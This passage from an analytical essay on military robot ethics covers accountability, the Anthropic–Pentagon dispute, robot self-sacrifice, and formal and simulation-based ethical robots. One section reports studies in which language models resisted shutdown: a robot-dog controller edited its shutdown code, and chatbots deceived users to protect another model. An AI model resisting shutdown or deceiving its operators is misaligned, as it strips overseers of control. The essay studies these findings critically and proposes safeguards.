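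That was a reasonable answer for the rules, but it doesn't cover the software that recognises people in camera images. Nobody can tell why a modern recogniser labelled a farmer "combatant". Matthias's worry therefore applies to recognition, where it matters most because mistaken identity is one of the most likely ways for the robot to kill the wrong person.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't foresee exactly how it will turn out. A commander who knows that the robot mistakes one farmer in a thousand for a fighter, and activates it on a busy road anyway, has chosen that risk. But if nobody has told the operator the error rate, their signature only gives others someone to blame. The advisor's five steps don't include showing the operator this rate.

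The first premise also seems too strong. A shell with a hidden manufacturing fault may land on a house without anyone having committed a crime, and few people conclude that armies must give up artillery. Arkin and colleagues add that several weapons already use force autonomously to some degree. They also say that people object to anti-personnel mines because the mines can't distinguish combatants from civilians, not because nobody is responsible for them.

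*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly places AI in a long line of weapons, from artillery to precision missiles, that have distanced the people who use force from its consequences. On this view, AI speeds up the trend but doesn't fundamentally change its morality. But the road robot adds unpredictability as well as distance. Its operator doesn't know whom it will shoot, while a gun crew ten kilometres away knows roughly where its shell will land.

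So the argument doesn't show that nobody can be responsible, but it does give armies a good reason to measure the risks beforehand and record who makes each decision to accept them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Payne suspected that much of the responsibility lay with companies. A company that agrees has a reason to restrict what its customers do, and in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, fought the US Department of Defense in court over such a restriction. (The government now calls it the Department of War.)

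*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that the company did not believe Claude was safe for either use.

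On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a risk.

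He did so under two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the designation under one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The department was still free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

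The Washington case depended on whether a "supply chain risk" requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority thought it did not and focused on "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation.

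On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based this on only three major cases since 2018.

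The appeals court took the commander's objection to refusal seriously. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. But the restriction in dispute couldn't shut anything down because, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, it was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. The closest thing to a real refusal came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

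Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as replying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". That is a fair concern about future versions, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic's position also differs from the refusal Arkin wanted, because Arkin's robot blocks unlawful attacks and the department was asking only for lawful uses. The two positions overlap if a model can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, since using it to choose targets could then be unlawful. The department would have decided when Claude was good enough, and Anthropic was not willing to leave that decision to its customer. Pentagon officials said the two disputed uses were already off limits, according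 to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. For autonomous weapons, that claim is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which allows them after a senior review.

The government has a good argument that it should be in charge. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president, and a supplier that could withdraw its software in the middle of a war would have a great deal of power. But a restriction that both sides know about before the war is much less dangerous than a surprise refusal during one, because the department can plan around it or buy from someone else.

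The department chose to buy from someone else. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. One supplier's refusal may keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but it won't keep AI out of them if the other suppliers agree to "all lawful uses".

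## Whether a robot should sacrifice itself

A raider fires a rocket at the depot robot and misses. He reloads behind the wall of a farmhouse with a family inside. If the robot fires back, it will probably save itself, but a bullet may go through the wall. Many people would forgive a soldier for firing. The argument that a robot should hold its fire has four steps:

1. A soldier may expose civilians to some risk in order to save himself, because his life matters.
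2. A robot's survival does not matter in that way.
3. Nothing else about the robot's survival is important enough to justify the risk.
4. A robot therefore may not endanger civilians to save itself.

Arkin and colleagues write that robots don't need to appeal to self-defence, and so "can and should value civilian lives above their own continued existence". They admit that nobody can guarantee armies will build robots this way, but they think an ethical robot must have this property, and that human soldiers could probably never match it.

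Under this conclusion, Arkin's robot may still cause civilian deaths as a side effect of an attack that its mission requires, if the harm is proportionate. It may also defend soldiers who are under attack. But preventing the loss of the robot does not excuse a civilian's death.

### How much risk a soldier has to accept

Michael Walzer thought the usual doctrine of double effect was too lenient on soldiers, because they can easily avoid wanting civilians dead. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he proposed a "double intention", which requires attackers to aim only at the military target and to try to reduce the foreseeable harm to civilians, accepting risk to themselves.

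One of Walzer's examples comes from the memoir of a British soldier in the First World War. When soldiers cleared cellars, the safest method was to throw in a bomb and look around afterwards. In one French village, where civilians were hiding in some of the cellars, the soldiers shouted down first, although this gave any Germans below time to react. Walzer also praised Free French pilots who bombed targets in occupied France from a low altitude because it was more accurate, though more dangerous for them. He set the limit at roughly the point where more risk would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

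That limit changes when an army replaces soldiers with robots. A robot can go down into the cellar, call out and wait, and if it gets shot, the army can send another one. If the limit depends on how much the attacker stands to lose, and losing a robot is a smaller loss than losing a soldier, then an army with robots has to accept more risk to its equipment than it could ask of its soldiers.

In *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier?* (Opinio Juris, 2008), law professor Kenneth Anderson asked what this reasoning implies about human soldiers. In the legal test of proportionality, soldiers count only as part of the military advantage, as tanks do, and armies have often lost many soldiers to protect vital equipment. Anderson's hard case is a war like the one in Kosovo, where one side was so much stronger that losing a few more soldiers would arguably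 have made no military difference. If those soldiers' lives still count for anything when weighed against civilian lives, it must be because the soldiers are human beings.

Anderson recalled that prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal had given soldiers' lives some value of this kind. But Walzer told him that he did not see how the distinction between combatants and noncombatants could survive if armies weighed one group's lives against the other's. Anderson wrote that in practice commanders describe the value of their soldiers' lives as military advantage, and that wars are uncertain enough to make this plausible.

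If Walzer's remark is right, the first premise gives the wrong reason. A soldier may leave some risk with civilians because his army needs him to finish the operation, and an army may need a robot for the same reason. Soldiers and robots would then differ only in how hard they are to replace, which seems too harsh on soldiers. More plausibly, a soldier's wish to save his own life excuses him when he has only a second to decide, but does not entitle his commander to plan operations that shift the danger onto civilians. A robot has no life to save, so this excuse does not apply to it.

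The conclusion doesn't depend on settling this. If soldiers may never endanger civilians to save themselves, robots certainly may not. The first premise only explains why people might forgive a soldier for a shot that a robot should not take.

### Whether a robot has anything to sacrifice

People who sacrifice themselves give up something that matters to them, though not necessarily their life. The philosopher Carbonell argues that a sacrifice can damage someone's identity or capacity to act morally, and that such damage is not just a loss of wellbeing. As far as anyone can tell, a guard robot made of motors, cameras and software has nothing like this to lose. When a rocket destroys it, the army loses a machine and the people it was guarding lose some protection. "Expendable" would be more accurate than "self-sacrificing", though the second is a convenient name for the behaviour.

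This also means that a robot cannot meet Walzer's demand to accept costs. Its owner meets the demand by buying enough robots to lose some and writing orders that allow for the losses.

The second premise would fail as it stands if a robot had interests, for example because it could suffer. But those interests might make little difference in the case of the family in the farmhouse, because the robot would still be a combatant, and on Walzer's view armies may not trade civilians' lives for those of combatants.

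A robot's rights would matter more to its own side. *Morality and self-sacrifice, martyrdom and self-denial*, a philosophy paper that starts with Socrates' refusal to help arrest an innocent man, argues that a person's basic rights limit how much sacrifice morality can require. If robots had such rights, an army would need a good reason to send one to its destruction, and saving a crate of rations would not be enough. Engineers might try to avoid this problem by building robots that wanted to die for others, but a robot's consent would mean little if its manufacturer had installed it. Conscription raises a similar worry. A reader of Anderson's article suggested that anyone who agrees with Walzer about combatants may have to oppose conscription, since conscripts did not choose to be combatants.

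Backups would also make it harder to say what the robot would lose. If the army had copied its memory an hour earlier and could load it into a new body, the robot might lose only that hour, or its whole existence if the copy would not be the same robot.

### Other reasons to keep a robot intact

The third premise is the weakest, because a robot can be important to people without having any interests of its own. Suppose the robot is guarding a shelter of 40 civilians. If the rocket destroys the robot, there is a 10% chance that raiders will reach the shelter before a replacement arrives, and they would kill ten people on average, so the expected loss from holding fire is one life. If firing back has a 30% chance of killing one person in the farmhouse, the expected loss from firing is 0.3 lives, assuming the shot stops the raider. The robot then has a good reason to fire, which is to protect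 the people in the shelter. If a second robot nearby reduced the raiders' chance of reaching the shelter to 1%, the expected loss from holding fire would be only 0.1 lives, and the first robot should let itself be hit.

At the depot, the robot is guarding soldiers and supplies. On Walzer's view, the army has to weigh the danger to the family against the military advantage of the robot's survival there, rather than simply add up the lives on each side.

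The robot's price belongs in that comparison too, as a tank's would. But it is a poor reason to shoot towards a farmhouse, because an army that plans to use robots near civilians can buy ones cheap enough to lose.

An enemy who captures a robot might also obtain codes or software from it. The obvious remedy is for the robot to erase its memory, which endangers nobody. Blowing itself up would also protect the secrets, but it might kill a child who had come to look at the wreck.

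Finally, an attack on the robot may be the start of an attack on the people behind it. The raider with the rocket probably wants the robot out of the way so that his comrades can reach the depot, in which case shooting him would protect people. But a thief after the robot's battery or a boy throwing stones is not planning a raid. If designers treated every attack on the robot as an attack on its unit, they would bring back the self-defence that Arkin wanted to remove. They should require some evidence, beyond the damage to the robot, that people are in danger.

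So the conclusion should be amended to say that a robot may not endanger civilians to preserve itself, but may sometimes accept a risk to them for the sake of people who depend on it.

### The law on defending a machine with lethal force

Military rules on self-defence mostly assume that the vehicle under threat has people on board. In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Herb Lin (2016) quotes the American rules, under which unit commanders always keep the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units, and other American forces nearby, against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. If an anti-aircraft radar locks onto a crewed aircraft, the crew may have the right to destroy the radar with a missile. Lin asks whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority, but does not answer the question.

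The question had come up two years earlier in the comments on Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014). Ian Henderson, one of the lawyers who wrote the post, asked a commenter who had drafted an article on self-defence whether the article discussed using force to defend the drone itself. It did not, and the commenter asked Henderson for ideas.

An article from the Royal Australian Navy compares a corporal and a frigate captain who have each survived one attack and expect another. When a threat to life is imminent, the corporal may shoot regardless of the rules of engagement, whereas the captain's power to shoot depends on them. An attack on a robot with no one aboard does not directly threaten life, so the corporal's right does not cover it. Any permission for the robot to fire in its own defence must come from its army's orders.

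In a war, this often makes little difference, because a raider who fires a rocket at the robot is usually a lawful target anyway. Self-defence matters more for the battery thief, and for incidents between countries that are not at war. Where the rules for police apply, the robot fairly clearly may not kill a thief to save a battery. *Written evidence*, submitted to the British parliament by Heyns, Akande and colleagues, cites the UN principle that officials may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Killing the thief might be justified if he were taking the machine gun and about to use it on someone, but again because that person was in danger.

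Experience with soldiers supports Arkin's wish for robots that do not defend themselves. A study of "hostile intent" by the Berlin think tank GPPi (2017) quotes an investigator who called American troops' use of self-defence "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Troops who fear for their lives may see hostile intent in a farmer just walking towards them. But the study warns that very narrow rules leave soldiers less able to respond to ambiguous threats, including threats to civilians. Arkin's robot would still have to judge whether a man walking towards soldiers is hostile, because it is allowed to defend them.

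Countries disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having, among other things, a crew under military discipline. But an American naval handbook would count uncrewed vessels as warships, which would give them the same immunity from other states. SCSPI, a Chinese think tank, objects to this in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that ships also have a duty to help people in danger at sea, and that it is not obvious how a vessel with nobody aboard could do so.

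### The strike on Iran that Trump called off

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft. President Trump prepared strikes on Iranian radar and missile batteries, then cancelled them. He said a general had told him 150 people would die, which he thought was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). Fortune (2019) quotes similar remarks from an interview.

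Accounts differ on how close the attack came to happening. Trump told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air, while a senior official quoted by USIP said planes were already flying.

Iran also drew attention to the difference between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. WOAI (2019) relays reports that Iran said it had held back from shooting down a US Navy plane carrying 35 people near the drone. Both sides may have had other reasons for restraint, and neither statement settles what the law allows. Trump also used "proportionate" in a different sense from the test for the farmhouse. He was comparing a retaliation with the attack that provoked it, and the 150 people would presumably have included Iranian soldiers.

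Still, a president who was ready to use force said publicly that the drone's lack of a crew was a reason not to kill people. But an enemy who expects such restraint may decide that drones are safe to shoot at. A government could respond to such an attack by destroying one of the enemy's uncrewed aircraft.

### A formal rule for self-sacrifice

Double effect looks like a good rule for deciding when a robot may let itself be destroyed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated the doctrine into logic that theorem-proving software can check. But the standard doctrine could not account for self-sacrifice, because it forbids using harm as a means. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe a version with an exception. An action complies if it meets these conditions:

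1. The robot believes that the action is not forbidden.
2. It believes that the good the action does, minus the harm, is greater than some positive amount γ.
3. It intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. It does not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones, unless it knows that the bad effects are confined to itself.
5. If there are bad effects, it would rather be in a different situation, where it did not have to act.

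Suppose a raider throws a grenade among three soldiers standing beside the depot robot. The robot can drive over the grenade so its hull absorbs the blast. No rule forbids this. The designers have valued each soldier's survival at 100 points and the robot at 20, and have set γ at 50. The net good is 280 points, so the action easily meets the second condition. The robot's goal is to keep the soldiers alive. Its own destruction is not part of that goal, since it would achieve the goal just as well if it survived the blast.

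For the fourth condition, the 2017 paper tests whether a bad effect is a means to the good effect by deleting every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect, then checking whether the good effect still follows. The bad effect here is the destruction of the robot, so the software deletes every statement that mentions the robot. Without those statements, nothing covers the grenade and the soldiers die. The robot's destruction therefore counts as a means, and the standard doctrine forbids the action. The exception permits it as long as only the robot is harmed.

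The ordinary doctrine seems to allow this action even without the exception, because the hull saves the soldiers and its destruction is only a side effect. The test can't distinguish using the robot's body from using its destruction, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect". The exception is more clearly needed when the damage itself achieves the goal, for example if the robot blows itself up to block a tunnel that leads to a shelter.

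The exception does not let the robot push a farmer onto the grenade, because the harm would fall on somebody else. But suppose the farmer is standing nearby and a splinter from the robot's hull would scratch him. Read literally, the exception would no longer apply, because the bad effects are not confined to the robot, and the robot would have to let three soldiers die to spare the farmer a scratch. A designer could avoid this by applying the fourth condition to each bad effect separately. The scratch is not a means to anything, and the robot's destruction, which is a means to saving the soldiers, harms only the robot.

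The five conditions establish when the robot may cause harm for the sake of something good, but they don't require it to do the good thing, so none of them obliges it to cover the grenade. If the designers want the robot to cover the grenade every time, they have to add an obligation, such as Payne's rule that it should protect the humans on its side. Govindarajulu and colleagues say that such software should be able to find the most ethical action, as well as check whether an action is permissible.

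It is sensible to let people choose whether to sacrifice themselves. Most of us regard a soldier who covers a grenade as a hero, but would not say that one who dived for cover had done wrong. The choice is the soldier's because his life is his own. This reason does not apply to a robot without interests, so designers could reasonably make covering the grenade its duty.

They also decide how much the robot's destruction counts. If they value the robot at zero, losing it is not a bad effect, and the exception is not needed. The fifth condition is odd for a robot with no preferences, and the 2017 version left it out of the formal logic because reasoning about how things might have been is hard to automate.

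### Winfield's robots and the hole

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took a different approach, in which a robot predicts the results of its possible actions and compares them. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One of them, A, had a "consequence engine" that simulated the robot and its surroundings every half second. Each time, it could test about 30 possible actions and look ten seconds ahead. A second robot, H, stood in for a human walking towards a hole without seeing it.

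The paper explains the idea with four possible actions and a scale of danger from 0, which is safe, to 10, which is fatal:

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | A bumps into the human before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls into the hole |

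If every action is equally safe for the human, A picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human, which here is moving ahead and to the right.

Under this rule, A ignores its own safety whenever the human's safety is at stake. A would still bump into the human if doing so would destroy A, making A's danger 10 instead of 4. It would even accept destruction to reduce the human's danger from 4 to 3. This would be a poor rule for the depot robot, which would let itself be destroyed to save someone from a bruise and then be unable to protect anyone from the next rocket. A designer could require a minimum benefit, as Govindarajulu and colleagues do with γ.

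In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H headed for the hole, and A left its own route, cut H off and then continued to its destination. It succeeded in every run. The third trial added another stand-in human, H2, at the same distance from the hole. A then had to choose, and the results of 33 runs were much worse:

| Result of the third trial | Runs |
|---|---|
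| A rescued both | 3 |
| A rescued one | 16 |
| A rescued neither | 14 |

In videos of the failures, A started towards one robot, then noticed the other and changed direction, losing so much time that both reached the hole. Winfield (2014) wrote in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that there had clearly been enough time to save one. A's successes depended partly on luck, since small differences in timing sometimes let it detect one danger first.

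The team had given A no rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. But A only had to pick one person and stick with that choice, which requires no theory of whose life matters more. A reader of the blog pointed out that in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing two equal evils chooses at random and does not hesitate again. A guard robot should probably also be able to change course if the situation really changes, for instance if one of the two people stops walking.

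The experiment shows that a simple machine can leave its task and take a risk to help somebody else, but the risk was tiny because the hole was only an area marked in software and H usually turned away when A came close. An external tracking system supplied A with the position of everything, and the simulation ran on a laptop. On the depot road, the robot would have to find the person and recognise the danger with its own sensors.

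Winfield and Vanderelst later developed the method in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, which proposed a fuller design that relies on internal simulations instead of checking logical statements. In a post on Robohub, Winfield described such a robot's ethics as consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions only by their results, and said it was much harder to see how to build one that followed duties or had virtues. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used three experiments to argue that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. A robot that can predict which movement will keep a person out of a hole can also predict which will send them into it. To make A cause that harm, an enemy who captured it would have to change only the part that compares the outcomes.

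### Soldiers' attachment to robots

Armies can use robots to spare people only if soldiers are willing to lose the robots, and there are signs that some are not. In 2007 the *Washington Post* described a test of a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect, that found mines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The robot worked as its designer, Mark Tilden, had intended, but the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

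Julie Carpenter, then at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists for a 2013 study. Some had named their robots, and they described feeling frustrated, angry or sad when they lost one. They said these feelings did not affect their work. That is reassuring, but people do not always know what influences their decisions, and those robots could neither talk nor choose to protect anyone.

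In *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?*, Maurer (2017) imagines J.O.E., a robot in an infantry squad that carries supplies, stands guard and tells dirty jokes. It cannot feel pain or fear, or disobey its programming. Maurer asks whether soldiers would honour it, mourn it, or put themselves in more danger to help it after shrapnel had knocked it down. He notes that the army trains soldiers never to leave a fallen comrade, and that this teaches loyalty to the group regardless of the comrade's qualities.

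Maurer leaves his questions open, but the last one should have a firm answer. If a soldier dies rescuing a robot that has just saved him, the robot has achieved nothing. Attachment could also do harm earlier, by making soldiers hesitate to send J.O.E. into the cellar first. An army could make its robots less likeable by leaving out the jokes, but soldiers might then trust them less. It could also have soldiers practise abandoning robots in training, which would at least show whether they were willing to.

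### AI models that resist being switched off

Arkin assumed that engineers could leave self-preservation out of a robot. That was reasonable for the software of 2009, in which somebody had to write every goal. The assumption is less safe for a robot run by a language model, because a system trying to finish a task has a reason to keep running. The depot robot, for example, can't hold the road until Friday if somebody switches it off on Wednesday, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

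Researchers have seen behaviour like this on a physical robot. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a report from February 2026, describes a language model that controlled a robot dog and had orders to patrol a room containing a button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the code that would carry it out. It did this in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the physical dog could be from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance rarer but did not eliminate it in the simulated trials.

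It is less clear why models do this. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined an earlier test by Palisade Research, in which a model worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials of each version, depended heavily on its instructions:

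| What the instructions said | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their trials under each of the last two versions. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. The researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the test offered little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their tests, Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than theirs.

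A reader objected that this doesn't address the worry, because the model had still worked out that a shutdown would interfere with its goal. Designers, the reader added, can't write an instruction for every situation in which that reasoning might lead to harm. Someone replied in the same discussion that there was evidence only of a model trying to finish its current task, not of one trying to preserve itself in general. This distinction matters to researchers studying how training affects models, but less to an operator trying to shut the robot down, since the robot may stay on either way.

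The findings suggest that the order to stop should explicitly outrank the mission, and that the switch should cut the power directly, without relying on software the model can edit. Neither precaution would necessarily help with the behaviour that Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, where chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. An army that uses robots in groups would want to know whether one robot might interfere when an operator tries to sacrifice another.

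These experiments tested whether a model would let someone switch it off, not whether it would sacrifice itself to save somebody. A model might do well on one and badly on the other. Covering a grenade fits the goal of a robot whose only task is to protect the soldiers beside it, but it conflicts with the goal of a robot ordered to patrol until Friday. A useful test would give a robot a long task, drop a simulated grenade near a person halfway through, and record whether the robot's choice changed with how much work it had left.

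## When the requirements conflict

A robot ordered to patrol until Friday can't finish the patrol if it covers a grenade on Wednesday. Conflicts like this come mostly from duties to act. A robot can obey any number of prohibitions by standing still with its gun switched off, but standing still may break a duty to protect somebody or complete a mission. The rules on attack in the law of war are mostly prohibitions and precautions, which an army can satisfy by not attacking. Asimov's "through inaction" clause and Payne's rules on protecting people and achieving the user's intentions are duties to act, so they conflict with other rules much more often. Arkin's obligations also look like duties to act, but in his design any prohibition overrides them.

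### Where the requirements collide

Arkin's governor blocks an attack if the robot's certainty about the target is below a fixed threshold, while Payne's robot must "protect the humans on my side". Suppose a man runs towards four soldiers with something under his coat. The robot's certainty that he is an attacker is 80% after one second and would be 96% after four, but he will reach the soldiers in three. With a threshold of 95%, the robot can't shoot him in time. The law is more flexible, because Article 57 requires attackers to do what is *feasible* to verify a target, which depends on how much time they have. A threshold that fell as time ran out would copy this flexibility, but the robot would then shoot most readily when it had the least information. The robot would do better to drive between the man and the soldiers, which requires much less certainty because it probably won't kill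 him if he is harmless.

Payne's words "as humanely as possible" can bring gentler force into conflict with mission success. For example, a robot that has to get past a sentry at night will almost certainly succeed if it shoots him, while trying to capture him may give him time to shout. If "possible" means possible at all, the robot has to attempt the capture and will sometimes fail its mission. If it means possible without making the mission any less likely to succeed, the robot has to choose the more humane method only when the methods work equally well. Arkin's governor favours mission success, since its search for a weapon starts with the most effective one.

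The operator's intent can conflict with the law because the clause "those I want it to" doesn't protect the wounded sniper, whereas Article 41 does. This conflict is the easiest to settle because the law of war hardly ever requires anyone to kill, so the robot can hold its fire against the operator's wishes without breaking the law.

Payne's protection rule requires the robot to sacrifice itself for people, but "not at the expense of the mission". Losing a robot that the mission needs nearly always harms the mission, so this exception cancels most of the rule. Only a robot that the mission could spare would cover a grenade to protect people. The Strategy Bridge's *The First (and Only) Law of Robotic Warfare* (2021) describes the opposite hope, that designers will build military AI to protect human lives even at the expense of military goals.

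Protecting friendly soldiers can conflict with protecting enemy civilians, because Payne's robot protects only "the humans on my side", whereas Articles 51 and 57 protect civilians on every side. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that commanders have a moral duty to protect their troops and must therefore use autonomous weapons for risky work whenever feasible. Its example is breaching a door in a town, where a soldier stands exposed in the doorway to people who may be waiting inside. Sending a robot instead could ease the conflict, because nobody would need to fire through the door to keep a soldier safe. A robot would help less if the soldiers were already under fire.

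### Ranking, weighing and prohibiting

Under a strict ranking, a robot considers a lower requirement only if its options are equal on every higher one. Asimov's laws and Payne's protection rule both work this way. But when outcomes are uncertain, options are almost never exactly equal. If one plan has a 90% chance of completing the mission and another has an 89.9% chance, a robot that puts the mission first has to choose the first plan, even if four more people will die as a result.

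Designers could tell the robot to ignore small differences, say of less than five percentage points, but this can make its choices go round in a circle. Take three plans:

| Plan | Chance of completing the mission | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3 |
| B | 86% | 2 |
| C | 82% | 1 |

The robot ranks B above A because their chances are close enough to count as equal and fewer people would die under B. It ranks C above B for the same reason. But it ranks A above C because the eight-point difference in their chances is too large to ignore. Its final choice therefore depends on which plans it compares first.

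A ranking works better if its top requirement can be judged yes or no. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft that the company published on September 14 for the models it builds itself, puts human control at the top. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs new authorisation to continue past it. IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) adds that the model may not expand its own goals, and that any AI system it delegates work to must also obey shutdown instructions.

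Payne's robot puts the mission above the soldiers beside it, while Microsoft's model must abandon any task that conflicts with its code. The comparison is limited because Microsoft did not write the code for weapons. As of September, the company was not using the draft code in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Stopping can also do more harm on a battlefield than in an office. If somebody orders a robot to shut down while it is shielding soldiers, it may leave them exposed as it rolls to a halt. An army could reduce this danger by using separate commands to disable the gun and stop the wheels.

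Weighing puts everything on one scale, as the points for soldiers and robots did in the grenade case. This avoids absurdly giving up four lives for a tenth of a percentage point. But anything on the scale can be outweighed, so shooting one farmer would score better than not shooting if it would frighten off raiders who were going to kill two people.

Somebody also has to choose the weights, and one option is to learn them from the public. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) uses data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected roughly forty million decisions about self-driving car dilemmas from people in over two hundred countries. But the paper notes that people are much more willing to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person than to push someone in front of it, even though one person dies either way. A scale that counts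 only deaths can't represent that difference, and a majority's view about cars would be a poor reason to sacrifice an enemy child to save a soldier.

The remaining method is to set absolute prohibitions and weigh only the options they leave open. The law of war mostly works this way, as does Arkin's governor. Deliberately shooting the farmer is forbidden no matter what it would achieve, while unintended harm to civilians is weighed against the military advantage.

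But a ban on attacking civilians still depends on a threshold of certainty, so a change from 94.9% to 95.1% can turn a forbidden shot into a permitted one. Permitted risks also add up over many shots, as they did for the farmer who kept walking past the robot.

### A house that may hold a family

A robot is escorting four soldiers who are carrying a replacement radio to an outpost. On open ground, an enemy machine-gunner fires at them from the upper window of a farmhouse. A family of four lives in the house, and there is a 40% chance they are at home. Sandbags protect the gunner from the robot's machine gun, leaving the robot three options.

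The robot can shell the house. This has a 90% chance of killing the gunner, and would kill each member of the family with a probability of 50% if they are at home. It can drive into the line of fire and be destroyed while the soldiers run for cover and go on without it. Or the whole group can withdraw, and the outpost won't get its radio. These are invented figures for each option:

| | Shell the house | Drive into the line of fire | Withdraw |
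|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in the family | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected deaths among the soldiers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the gunner dies | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that the radio arrives | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| The robot | Survives | Lost | Survives |

**Asimov's laws** favour withdrawal. The First Law forbids injuring a human being, which rules out firing the shell even if the gunner is alone. No option guarantees that no human comes to harm, so the robot can at best minimise expected deaths, which are 0.4 if it drives into the line of fire and 0.3 if it withdraws. Under the Second Law, as quoted in The Glittering Eye's *The Three Laws*, robots must obey orders "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The order to deliver the radio therefore cannot outweigh a difference of 0.1 expected deaths, however badly the outpost needs the radio.

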